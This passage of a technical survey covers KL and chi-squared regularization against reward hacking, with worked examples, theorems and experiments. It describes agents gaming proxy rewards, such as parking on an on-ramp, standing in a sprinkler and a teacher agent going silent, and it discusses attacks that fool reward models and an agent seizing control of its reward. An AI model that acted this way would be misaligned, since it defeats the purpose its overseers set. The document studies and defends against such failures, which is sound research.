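Independence does most of the work. The regularized policy multiplies each probability by exp((V + X)/α), which equals exp(V/α)·exp(X/α). When V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so the agent achieves the same true utility as if it had been trained on V alone. If both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, then at α = 0.5 each rises by 2, at a KL divergence of 4 nats. Half of the proxy gain is real. (Strictly, the tails must be lighter than every exponential. With a tail of exp(−t), Z is already infinite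 at α = 1.)

Reward models' errors are unlikely to be independent of quality, and true utility can stop growing under stronger selection even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Plans within one standard deviation of average quality get scores with an error whose standard deviation is 2, while better and worse plans get exact scores. As the agent selects for higher scores, it mostly finds ordinary plans that were scored too generously. At α = 0.5 the average true utility is only 0.49, compared with 2 when the errors are independent. Kwa and colleagues say that true utility returns to 0 under extreme selection. The limit is actually 1, since the best of the noisily scored plans still have an advantage, but they are right that utility no longer grows without limit.

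The reward models they examined look light-tailed, and they suspect that this kind of dependence explains why heavy optimization against reward models still lowered true performance in a 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues.

Heavy-tailed errors can also cause problems for an agent that samples only from plans scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of utility but have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold improves true utility at first. Eventually almost every plan above the threshold is there because of a huge error, and Kwa and colleagues prove that average utility falls back to that of the reference policy. A quantilizer that keeps a fixed fraction of the reference policy's plans never reaches this limit.

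### What a bounded reward changes

The construction works only if scores grow as fast as the probabilities shrink, so capping the scores prevents it. If scores lie between 0 and 1, moving a share d of the probability can raise the average score by at most d. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats then limits the gain to less than 0.009.

A very high maximum helps much less. If scores follow the 1/t² tail up to a limit of 10 million, the agent can still gain 18 with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Language model rewards always have a maximum because there are only finitely many texts up to a given length. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it can take very large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well.

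Designers can clip large scores or grade answers as right or wrong, but clipping introduces its own errors when the true values are large. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two language reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had written.

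The Pythia model's scores were close to normally distributed, as were Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and included one outlier, but they were still consistent with a light tail. The Llama texts are more relevant because a reference policy generates sentences, not random tokens. Still, we can learn almost nothing from 16,000 samples about events with a probability of one in a million, let alone one in a trillion.

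So they also searched for high-scoring inputs directly, using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that people had developed for getting around chatbots' safety training. After 1,000 iterations, the best input scored 2.24, while Llama's own texts averaged 0.33. The logarithm of its probability under Llama was about −1,340. Suppose a policy outputs this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence is

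0.01·(log 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats

and its gain in average reward is

0.01·(2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.019

Kwa and colleagues report a gain of 0.02571, which comes from adding the two scores instead of subtracting them. The correct figure makes their conclusion slightly stronger. With the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats, an agent could sample only from the best 1.6 in a million of Llama's texts, which would raise the reward by almost five standard deviations if scores are normal. The text that the search found is far too improbable, and its score far too low, for the heavy-tail construction to work.

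Stronger searches have since found much worse inputs. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes an attack on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The attack trains a language model to produce token sequences that score highly, whether or not they mean anything. In its two versions, 97.6% and 100% of the outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. This is strong evidence that large errors exist, but it doesn't establish a heavy tail, which also depends on how likely a reference policy is to write such text.

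Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. When they ran the gibberish attack with a KL penalty, the scores of the outputs during training had a clearly heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. But these outputs came from a model that was learning to exploit the reward, while the theorem concerns the tail of scores for outputs sampled from the reference policy. Nobody has yet shown that a widely used reward model has a heavy tail under the reference policy.

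### A penalty that grows with the ratio

KL divergence allows the construction because it averages the logarithm of π(a)/ref(a). When plans become ten million times as likely, the logarithm is only 16. *Chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖ref) = Σ π(a)·π(a)/ref(a) − 1 = Σ (π(a) − ref(a))²/ref(a)

For the policy that gained 20 at a cost of 0.00015 nats, the chi-squared divergence is 100.

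This divergence limits how much any error with a finite variance can mislead the agent. Let e(a) be an error that averages zero under the reference and has standard deviation σ there. Then, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ π(a)e(a) = Σ [(π(a) − ref(a))/√ref(a)]·[√ref(a)·e(a)] ≤ σ·√χ²(π‖ref)

The error can be heavy-tailed and have no maximum. With a tail of 1/t³, for example, the variance is 0.75, so raising the average reward by 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300, but the KL divergence can be arbitrarily small. A tail of 1/t² is just heavy enough to make the variance infinite, so the inequality no longer limits the gain.

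Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a theory of reward hacking on this inequality. They note that designers usually choose a proxy by thinking of familiar behavior. Average speed, for example, seems a good proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. So they require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy.

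Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference. Their theorem is

true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·[proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)]

The proof applies the inequality above to the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which is the proxy minus ρ times the true reward. This part has variance 1 − ρ² under the reference.

Suppose ρ = 0.8 and the agent drops half of the reference policy's probability and doubles the frequency of everything it keeps. Its chi-squared divergence from the reference is then 1, so the subtracted term is 0.6. If the proxy reward rises by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. With ρ = 0.2, the same proxy gain guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than about 0.4 standard deviations.

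An agent that maximizes the right-hand side can't do worse than the reference, because staying at the reference gives a value of zero, but it may not do better. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every ρ between 0 and 1 there is a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive. The designer also has to know or guess ρ without being able to measure the true reward in full.

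### Why penalize visits and not just actions

The theorem uses the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures (the share of time each policy spends taking each action in each state). Standard training instead penalizes differences between the policies' action probabilities at each step.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared, no penalty based only on action probabilities can rule out reward hacking. In their counterexample, the reference policy leaves a good state for a permanently bad one with probability 1 − γ per step, and another policy leaves with twice that probability. With γ = 0.99, these probabilities are 1% and 2%, and the KL divergence in the good state is only 0.004 nats per step. Yet the good state's share of the time spent in these two states falls from 50% to 33%.

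The two kinds of penalty are equal for a language model that answers a single prompt, because the whole answer counts as one action. They can differ when the model uses tools or talks with a user over several turns.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on five problems in which optimizing the proxy leads to reward hacking:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. An unregularized agent parks its car on the highway on-ramp, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars behind it wait forever.
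- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In a diabetes simulator, the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- A 1.4-billion-parameter language model trains against a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stands in for the true reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

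The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
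| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did far worse than the reference every time. Penalizing visits helped most in the diabetes simulator, where a penalty on actions did not improve on the reference. Replacing KL with chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato world. In the pandemic simulator, KL did slightly better than chi-squared (−10.24 against −10.68) when the penalty covered visited states but ignored actions.

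For the language model, chi-squared mainly made training more reliable. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the reference's. The median win rate was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL. Across the five runs, however, the win rate with chi-squared stayed between 52.0% and 54.0%, while one KL run fell to 11.9%.

These figures make every method look better than it would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, and a designer who can't measure true reward can't choose the weight that way. In the diabetes simulator, only three of the seven weights they tried for chi-squared on visits beat the reference. The largest weight gave −113.3, well below the reference's −72.6, although in theory a strong penalty should bring the agent back to the reference. The likely cause is approximation error, since nobody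 can compute the divergence between visits exactly in these simulators. A second neural network estimates the ratios instead, and the experimenters had to clip its output to keep training stable.

Zhang and colleagues tested a related penalty, the Rényi divergence, whose order sets how heavily it weights large ratios. Order 1 is KL and order 2 is log(1 + χ²). They made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the modified scores. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With orders from 2 to 10, it typically rose and leveled off. The same pattern appeared under the gibberish attack for orders 2 and 4.

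Part of this advantage may come from a stronger penalty, because Zhang and colleagues used a weight of 1 for every order, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises. Their theorem bounds the reward gain at any fixed Rényi divergence. It covers tails such as exp(−√t), which count as heavy but are much lighter than power laws such as 1/t².

### Chi-squared penalties for learning from comparisons

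Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model without a separate reward model, using pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It treats α·log(π(a)/ref(a)) as the policy's implicit reward for answer a. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change one line of the algorithm, replacing log z with z + log z, where z is π(a)/ref(a). This corresponds to a penalty of α·(χ²/2 + KL).

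The new term greatly reduces the largest possible ratio z. At the optimum, α(z + log z) equals the reward minus a constant. Some answer must have a ratio of 1 or less, and for that answer z + log z is at most 1. If rewards differ by at most R, then z + log z is at most 1 + R/α for every other answer. Since log z is positive when z is above 1, no ratio can exceed 1 + R/α. For R = 1 and α = 0.1, the limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 for KL alone. The fatal drug combination would go from one patient in a million to at most 11 in a million.

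The earlier continuity proof still holds if we add a convex penalty such as chi-squared to the KL penalty, so value errors of ε move at most ε/(2α) of the probability.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues also bound how much data the method needs. To come within a given distance of another policy's true reward, the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to 1 + χ², where χ² is that policy's divergence from the reference. For a policy that always gives the prescription doctors choose 90% of the time, 1 + χ² is 1.11. Known guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on the largest value of 1 + χ² among all the policies the model could learn, and the value for a policy that always gives the fatal combination is a million.

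The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The answers in each pair come from the reference policy.
- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference in true reward.
- The true reward has a known range, and so do the rewards that the model's policies imply.
- The model is able to represent the best regularized policy.

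The bound on the loss also contains a factor of exp(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5, and it depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind if people's preferences can be circular, so that they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) extends the approach to training data that includes ratings as well as comparisons, and proves a similar guarantee. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) analyzes another variant for finite sets of prompts and answers.

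All of these guarantees concern errors from having too few comparisons. They don't cover a side effect that the people making the comparisons overlook, because the "true" reward in the theorem leaves it out too.

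## When the reference policy is itself flawed

The protections so far assume a reference policy that rarely does harm, but real reference policies have faults. Suppose two drugs treat the same illness, and doctors prescribe the worse one to 90% of patients out of habit. A KL-regularized agent starts from the doctors' 9 to 1 odds in favor of the worse drug and multiplies them by exp(−Δ/α), where Δ is the better drug's advantage in estimated value. The odds become even only when Δ reaches α·log 9, or about 2.2α.

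### Habits and precautions get the same protection

The table compares two hypothetical cases. In the first, the better drug is worth 0.1 more and the agent knows this exactly. In the second, the doctors give a fatal combination to one patient in a million, and the agent mistakenly values that combination at 1 more than everything else.

| Temperature α | Patients who get the worse drug | Patients who get the fatal combination |
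|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 99.8% |
| 0.02 | 5.7% | over 99.9% |

With a strong penalty, the policy keeps the doctors' bad habit almost unchanged. A penalty weak enough for half the patients to get the better drug is too weak to prevent the disaster. The formula includes the reference policy's probabilities but not the reasons for them.

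The ratio limit from the section on trusted references does better here. If the agent can't take any action more than ten times as often as the doctors do, at α = 0.02 it still gives the worse drug to only 5.7% of patients, and at most 10 in a million get the fatal combination. This works because the doctors already prescribe the better drug to 10% of patients. If they prescribed it to 1%, the agent could prescribe it to at most 10%.

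Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the reference still influences the policy even when the reward model is perfect. They want a language model to reproduce the spread of people's preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a perfect reward model scores A higher by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. At α = 1, the policy picks A 95% of the time if the reference picks it 90% of the time, but only 21% of the time if the reference picks it 10% of the time. At α = 0.1, both policies pick A at least 99.8% of the time. This nearly removes the reference's bias, but it also nearly eliminates the answer that 30% of people prefer, which Xiao and colleagues call *preference collapse*. They also show that other penalties from the family that includes KL and chi-squared don't remove the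 bias.

Their remedy is an entropy bonus with a temperature of 1, which gives A exactly 70%. In practice they apply it only among answers that resemble natural language. It lowered the KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Since the method is designed to reduce this divergence, we can't tell from the drop whether the answers became more useful.

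A fault in the reference can also spread to the reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a base model that tends to sound confident when it is correct, which can lead a reward model to reward confidence itself. The reference and the reward then share a fault, so neither corrects the other.

### How small changes in the reference spread

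The exponent of the regularized policy is the sum of the log reference probability and Q(a)/α. Changing every reference probability by a factor of at most exp(δ) therefore has the same effect as a value error of at most αδ. Substituting αδ for ε in the earlier bound, ε/(2α), gives δ/2, so at most that fraction of the probability moves, whatever the temperature. For example, if every reference probability rises or falls by at most 10%, δ is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105, and at most 5.3% of the probability moves.

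A small total variation distance between two references does not guarantee that the final policies will be close. Suppose one reference never takes a certain action, and a second takes it with probability one in a million but otherwise matches the first. The total variation distance between them is only 0.000001. If the agent overestimates the action's value by 1, and all the other actions are equally good, then at α = 0.05 the action's weight under the second reference is 0.000001·exp(20), or about 485, while the other actions have a total weight of about 1. The action therefore gets 99.8% of the probability in the final policy, compared with none under the first reference. A tester would need about three million samples from the second reference to have a 95% chance of seeing the action even once.

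The policy is still continuous in this distance if the values have a fixed range and α doesn't change. Its formula is Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(Q/α) as the likelihood and the policy as the posterior. Sprungk (2019) proves in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* that the posterior changes by at most 2/Z times the change in the prior, where Z is the prior's average of exp((Q − Q_max)/α) and Q_max is the highest value. If values differ by at most R, this multiple can be as large as 2·exp(R/α), which is 970 million for R = 1 and α = 0.05. If values have no upper limit, no fixed multiple bounds the change.

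Z is small when the reference rarely takes the actions with the highest estimates. Sprungk's upper bounds do not establish whether the policy becomes more sensitive to changes in the reference in that case. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, prove lower bounds showing that in general it does. Tiny faults in the reference therefore matter most when the agent's estimates favor actions the reference almost never takes.

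### Regularizing to an imitation

A designer usually can't use the trusted policy itself as the reference, because nobody knows the exact probability that a doctor would prescribe a given drug or that a person would write a given sentence. The reference is instead a model trained to predict what people do. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues study how this substitution affects the KL penalty.

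KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two policies that are close to a third can be infinitely far from each other. Suppose doctors never give a certain fatal drug combination, but a model trained on their records gives it to 0.5% of patients. The divergence of the doctors from the model is only 0.005 nats, so the model looks like an excellent imitation. An agent that copies the model exactly incurs no KL penalty, but its divergence from the doctors is infinite.

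Training a predictor makes KL(trusted‖imitation) small, and the penalty makes KL(agent‖imitation) small. The designer needs KL(agent‖trusted) to be small, and the other two don't ensure it. A limit on ratios would. If the imitation never gives an action more than C times its probability under the trusted policy, then

KL(agent‖trusted) ≤ KL(agent‖imitation) + log C

This holds because the two divergences differ by the agent's average of log(imitation/trusted), which can't exceed log C. An imitation that at most doubles each probability adds at most 0.69 nats. But a careful imitator has to leave some probability on behavior it can't yet rule out. If the people it imitates would never behave that way, C is infinite.

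### Little constraint after a new event

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an ideal imitator that treats every computer program that outputs probabilities as a possible model of trusted human demonstrators. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits. This scheme, called Solomonoff induction, formalizes a preference for simple explanations. After observing the demonstrators for a while, the imitator reweights the programs by how well each predicted their actions. An agent then takes over and maximizes a reward, with a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator.

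Suppose something happens that has never happened before, such as a hospital switching to a new records system. Cohen and colleagues prove that from then on, some policy with nearly the highest achievable reward stays within a fixed divergence of the imitator for the rest of the agent's life. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any program in the imitator's mixture and write a modified copy: behave like the original until the new event, then search for a policy whose expected reward exceeds a chosen target, and follow it.
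2. Count the extra code, and call its length D bits. The copy needs a description of the event, of the reward function and of a number that encodes the target, plus a fixed amount of code for the search. Each bit halves a program's starting weight, so the copy has at least 2^(−D) times the weight of the original.
3. Until the event happens, the original and the copy make identical predictions. No amount of past data can favor one over the other, so their relative weights stay the same.
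4. After the event, all the copies follow the same high-reward policy, and together they have at least 2^(−D) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−D) times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it.

The divergence is then at most D·log 2 nats. (The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, so its bound is looser than the one the proof supports.) Over a million actions, even an average limit of 0.0001 nats per action allows 100 nats, enough for 144 bits of extra code. The agent can also imitate people until the event and leave all of its allowed divergence for afterward.

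The last step of the proof bounds the ratio for every sequence, so the stricter cap on the largest ratio also allows this policy if the cap is at least 2^D. Changing the measure of distance from the reference doesn't solve the problem, because the flaw is in the reference itself.

More training data barely helps, because the amount of data doesn't appear in the bound. A longer history matters only because the simplest events have already happened, so describing a new one takes more code. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of a new event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "it is now step T", since some very large values of T, such as a trillion, have very short descriptions.

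The simplest such event may not occur within the agent's working life, but any step can serve as the event. Specifying one of the first billion steps takes at most about 40 bits, so a billion steps of data add no more than about 28 nats to the divergence. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The danger of a nearly maximal reward is a separate assumption. Cohen and colleagues argue that a very capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of the process that determines it, even if the people it imitates would never do so. The theorem also relies on an ideal imitator that no computer can run exactly. A trained network might give "imitate people, then start maximizing reward" far less probability than the ideal imitator does, or more, and we can't tell which from the proof.

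### The silent teacher

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used the Mixtral-8x7B base model as the reference policy for an agent that played a teacher talking with a student. Mixtral also wrote the student's replies. A separate model scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

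They first tried an ordinary penalty per token, but couldn't find a good weight. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty hardly mattered. A penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a network that could never exceed a fixed KL budget for the conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

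The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short exchanges leave room for more rewards. The 20-nat agents used much of their budget in the first few turns to establish mutual silence, and maintaining it then used almost no more. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. The 10-nat agents used their budget in the same way but only partly succeeded.

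GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first agent in each pair:

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

When the experimenters doubled the conversation's length and kept the total KL budget the same, the average divergence per token halved. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. Once the agent has used enough of its budget to start a pattern, a longer conversation contains more of that pattern.

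The experiment tests only parts of the theory. It shows that a real language model assigns enough probability to a simple, odd behavior for an agent to amplify it with only a small KL divergence from the model. It doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they maximize reward, since silence is simple regardless of its reward and just happened to earn high reward here. The experiment also didn't include an unprecedented event.

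The results also don't distinguish a flaw in the imitation from the effect of a large budget. Even with a perfect reference, a budget of 20 nats lets an agent make a one-in-485-million event almost certain. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human-written conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student making remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is further from human behavior than from the model that imitates it. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

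### Asking for help when plausible models disagree

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its models, so it gives a strange action some probability if even one model does.

Suppose three models of the doctors are still plausible:

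| | Drug A | Drug B | Fatal combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Model 2 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 100% |
| Model 3 | 94% | 5% | 1% | 100% |
| Average | 89.7% | 8.3% | 2% | 100% |
| Minimum | 85% | 5% | 0% | 90% |

The minimums add up to only 90%, and the remaining 10% is the probability that the imitator asks a doctor what to do. The idea of planning for the worst plausible model comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which applied it to an agent that maximizes reward and asks a mentor for help less and less often. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) adapted it to an imitator.

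A model of the demonstrator counts as plausible if its current weight is at least a chosen fraction c of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it by weight. If the correct model starts with weight w, it remains plausible forever with probability at least 1 − c/w.

As long as it does, the minimum can't exceed the true probability of any action, so C is 1 in the ratio bound above. Any agent within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the trusted people, and it has zero probability of taking an action they would never take. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

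Even when the guarantee holds, it limits how often the agent can act without asking. If the minimums add up to 90%, an agent that always acts without asking has a divergence of at least log(1/0.9), about 0.105 nats, at that step. A hundred such steps use up about 10.5 nats of the divergence budget before the agent has improved on the doctors at all. If the models disagree completely, every minimum is zero and the agent can only ask. A large budget is still as risky as it would be with the real doctors as the reference, because the pessimistic imitator only restores the guarantee that a trusted reference gives.

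Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum, over all time, of the cubed probability that the imitator asks for help is finite, so asking must eventually become rare. With n possible actions, the expected sum is at most n·(24/w + 12)/c³. They illustrate the method with a simulated travel agency that learns which restaurants each of three clients likes, using about half a million candidate models and c = 10⁻¹⁴. If the models start with equal weight, the limit is around 10⁵⁰. In 20 simulated runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left the agency. About three-eighths of the steps involved a client request, so the imitator asked for help on about 4% of requests.

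This gap between bound and practice is encouraging, but the simulation satisfied the method's most demanding assumption, that one of the candidate models is exactly right. No model describes a human doctor exactly. Cohen and colleagues also couldn't test their proposal to use the method as a reference for anything as complex as language, because the computation was infeasible at the time. They considered replacing the full set of plausible models with a handful of trained networks, but were reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

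### Sampling where several models agree

A practical method with a similar structure appeared a year later. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then computes the probability that each of the k models gives this answer, and accepts the answer with probability

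(average of the s smallest probabilities)/(average of all k)

If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R failures it abstains. With s = 1, the average of the s smallest is the minimum over models, as in the pessimistic imitator.

In each round, the chance of producing a given answer equals the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it, which can't exceed the average over the s safe models. Over R rounds, the risk of any kind of unsafe answer is therefore at most R times the average risk of the safe models, even if the other models are malicious. If such a sampler served as the reference for a KL penalty, the ratio bound would hold with C = R and the average of the safe models as the trusted policy.

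How often the algorithm abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 20%, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Lowering this bound to 1% takes 44 rounds, which multiplies the limit on risk by 44 and adds log 44, or 3.8 nats, to the divergence bound.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, with two ordinary sources and a malicious one that hid a credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random returns a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because both ordinary sources were the same image model and gave identical probabilities, while the malicious source was certain to produce its own picture, which made that picture stand out.

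For long texts, the overlap between separately trained language models can be exponentially small, in which case the algorithm would nearly always abstain. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. Agreement also doesn't reveal faults that the models share. The researchers note that a jailbreak for one language model often works on many others, so the method is better suited to a backdoor planted in a minority of the models.

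*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) replaces the abstention with a fallback. When every round fails, its method returns one of the rejected answers that had the highest chances of acceptance. The safety proof applies when the number of rounds is large. Always answering makes the system more useful, but an agent can no longer use abstention as a signal to ask a person. Both methods combine existing models to produce answers. Neither trains an agent to maximize reward while staying near the combined distribution, so the remedy that Cohen and colleagues proposed remains untested as a reference for reinforcement learning.

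### When a flawed reference is better than none

Even a poor reference policy can help, because an unregularized agent has nothing to limit the damage from a faulty reward. In Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic simulator, the reference did much worse than an agent trained on the true reward, but penalizing KL divergence from the reference prevented the far larger losses that came from maximizing the proxy reward alone.

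The results with silent teachers support the same conclusion. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the agent with a KL budget of 10 nats to the one with a budget of 20 nats in 82% of comparisons. Both agents had the same imperfect reference policy, and the one that stayed closer to it behaved better.

Whether a KL penalty helps depends on whether the reference or the reward has the worse faults. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares training with and without the penalty under two reward models. Training with the penalty gave much better results when the reward model was an ordinary one. Training without it did better after the reward model was fine-tuned to be pessimistic, which made it less likely to overrate unfamiliar answers. Once the reward is harder to exploit, the penalty mostly holds the agent back. This result depends on the reward model being pessimistic enough, which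 is hard to check for the rare answers that matter most.

### What the reference has to cover

A flawed reference is useful only if it takes good actions often enough for the agent to build on them. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study this for *Best-of-N* sampling, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They define the model's *coverage profile* at N, relative to a distribution that gives good answers, as the probability that an answer drawn from that distribution is at least N times as likely under it as under the model. They prove that Best-of-N works if and only if this probability is low.

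KL divergence can be the same for a reference policy that is weak on every prompt and one that almost never succeeds on some prompts. Suppose every prompt has one correct answer. Reference 1 gives it 10% of the time on every prompt. Reference 2 always gives it on 90% of prompts, but only once in ten billion attempts on the rest. An ideal policy that always answers correctly has the same average divergence, 2.3 nats, from both references. With 100 draws, Best-of-N finds the correct answer 99.997% of the time with reference 1 and 90% of the time with reference 2.

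The difference between the two references carries over to a regularized agent. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. At α = 0.1, the agent based on reference 1 is right 99.96% of the time. The agent based on reference 2 still almost never answers the difficult prompts correctly, because the reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only exp(10), or about 22,000. The reward advantage would have to be 23α to even the odds on those prompts.

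Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task. The models' divergence from the data kept falling during training, but their coverage sometimes got worse. The checkpoint with the lowest divergence gave worse Best-of-N results than one chosen by a method designed for coverage. A reference policy with lower divergence can therefore be worse for further training. The next section describes a similar effect of overconfidence in robotics tasks.

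Some training methods can fail even when the base model has good coverage. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure coverage by the average number of attempts a model needs to produce a best answer. They construct a problem where the base model needs at most six, and apply REINFORCE, a basic training method that increases the probability of answers with above-average reward. During training, the probability of the best answer becomes exponentially small even though the average reward keeps rising, and recovering takes exponentially many steps.

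This happens because the change in each answer's score depends on how common the answer already is. In a simple softmax policy with one adjustable score per answer, a training step raises each score in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage over the average reward. Suppose the best answer earns a reward of 1 and has a probability of 1/6, a good answer earns 0.95 and has a probability of 80%, and everything else earns 0. The best answer has three times the advantage of the good one, but its score rises by only 0.012 units, while the good one's rises by 0.019. The step therefore makes the good answer more probable and the best answer less probable.

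Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that a KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this collapse, whatever its strength. A strong penalty keeps the final policy too close to the base model to be nearly optimal, while a weak one pulls the policy back only after the best answer has become extremely rare. The exact optimum under a weak penalty would be good enough, but training takes too long to reach it. In their analysis, repeatedly updating the reference during training avoids the collapse. A later section covers this approach in practice.

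Coverage also conflicts with the pessimism that protects against disasters. Suppose the doctors have used the best treatment only a few times, and one plausible model of them predicts that they will never use it again. The pessimistic imitator then gives the treatment a probability of zero, as it does the fatal combination, and an agent regularized to that imitator can't choose the treatment, however high its estimated value. The patient gets it only if the agent asks a doctor and the doctor prescribes it.

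## Experiments in simulated control

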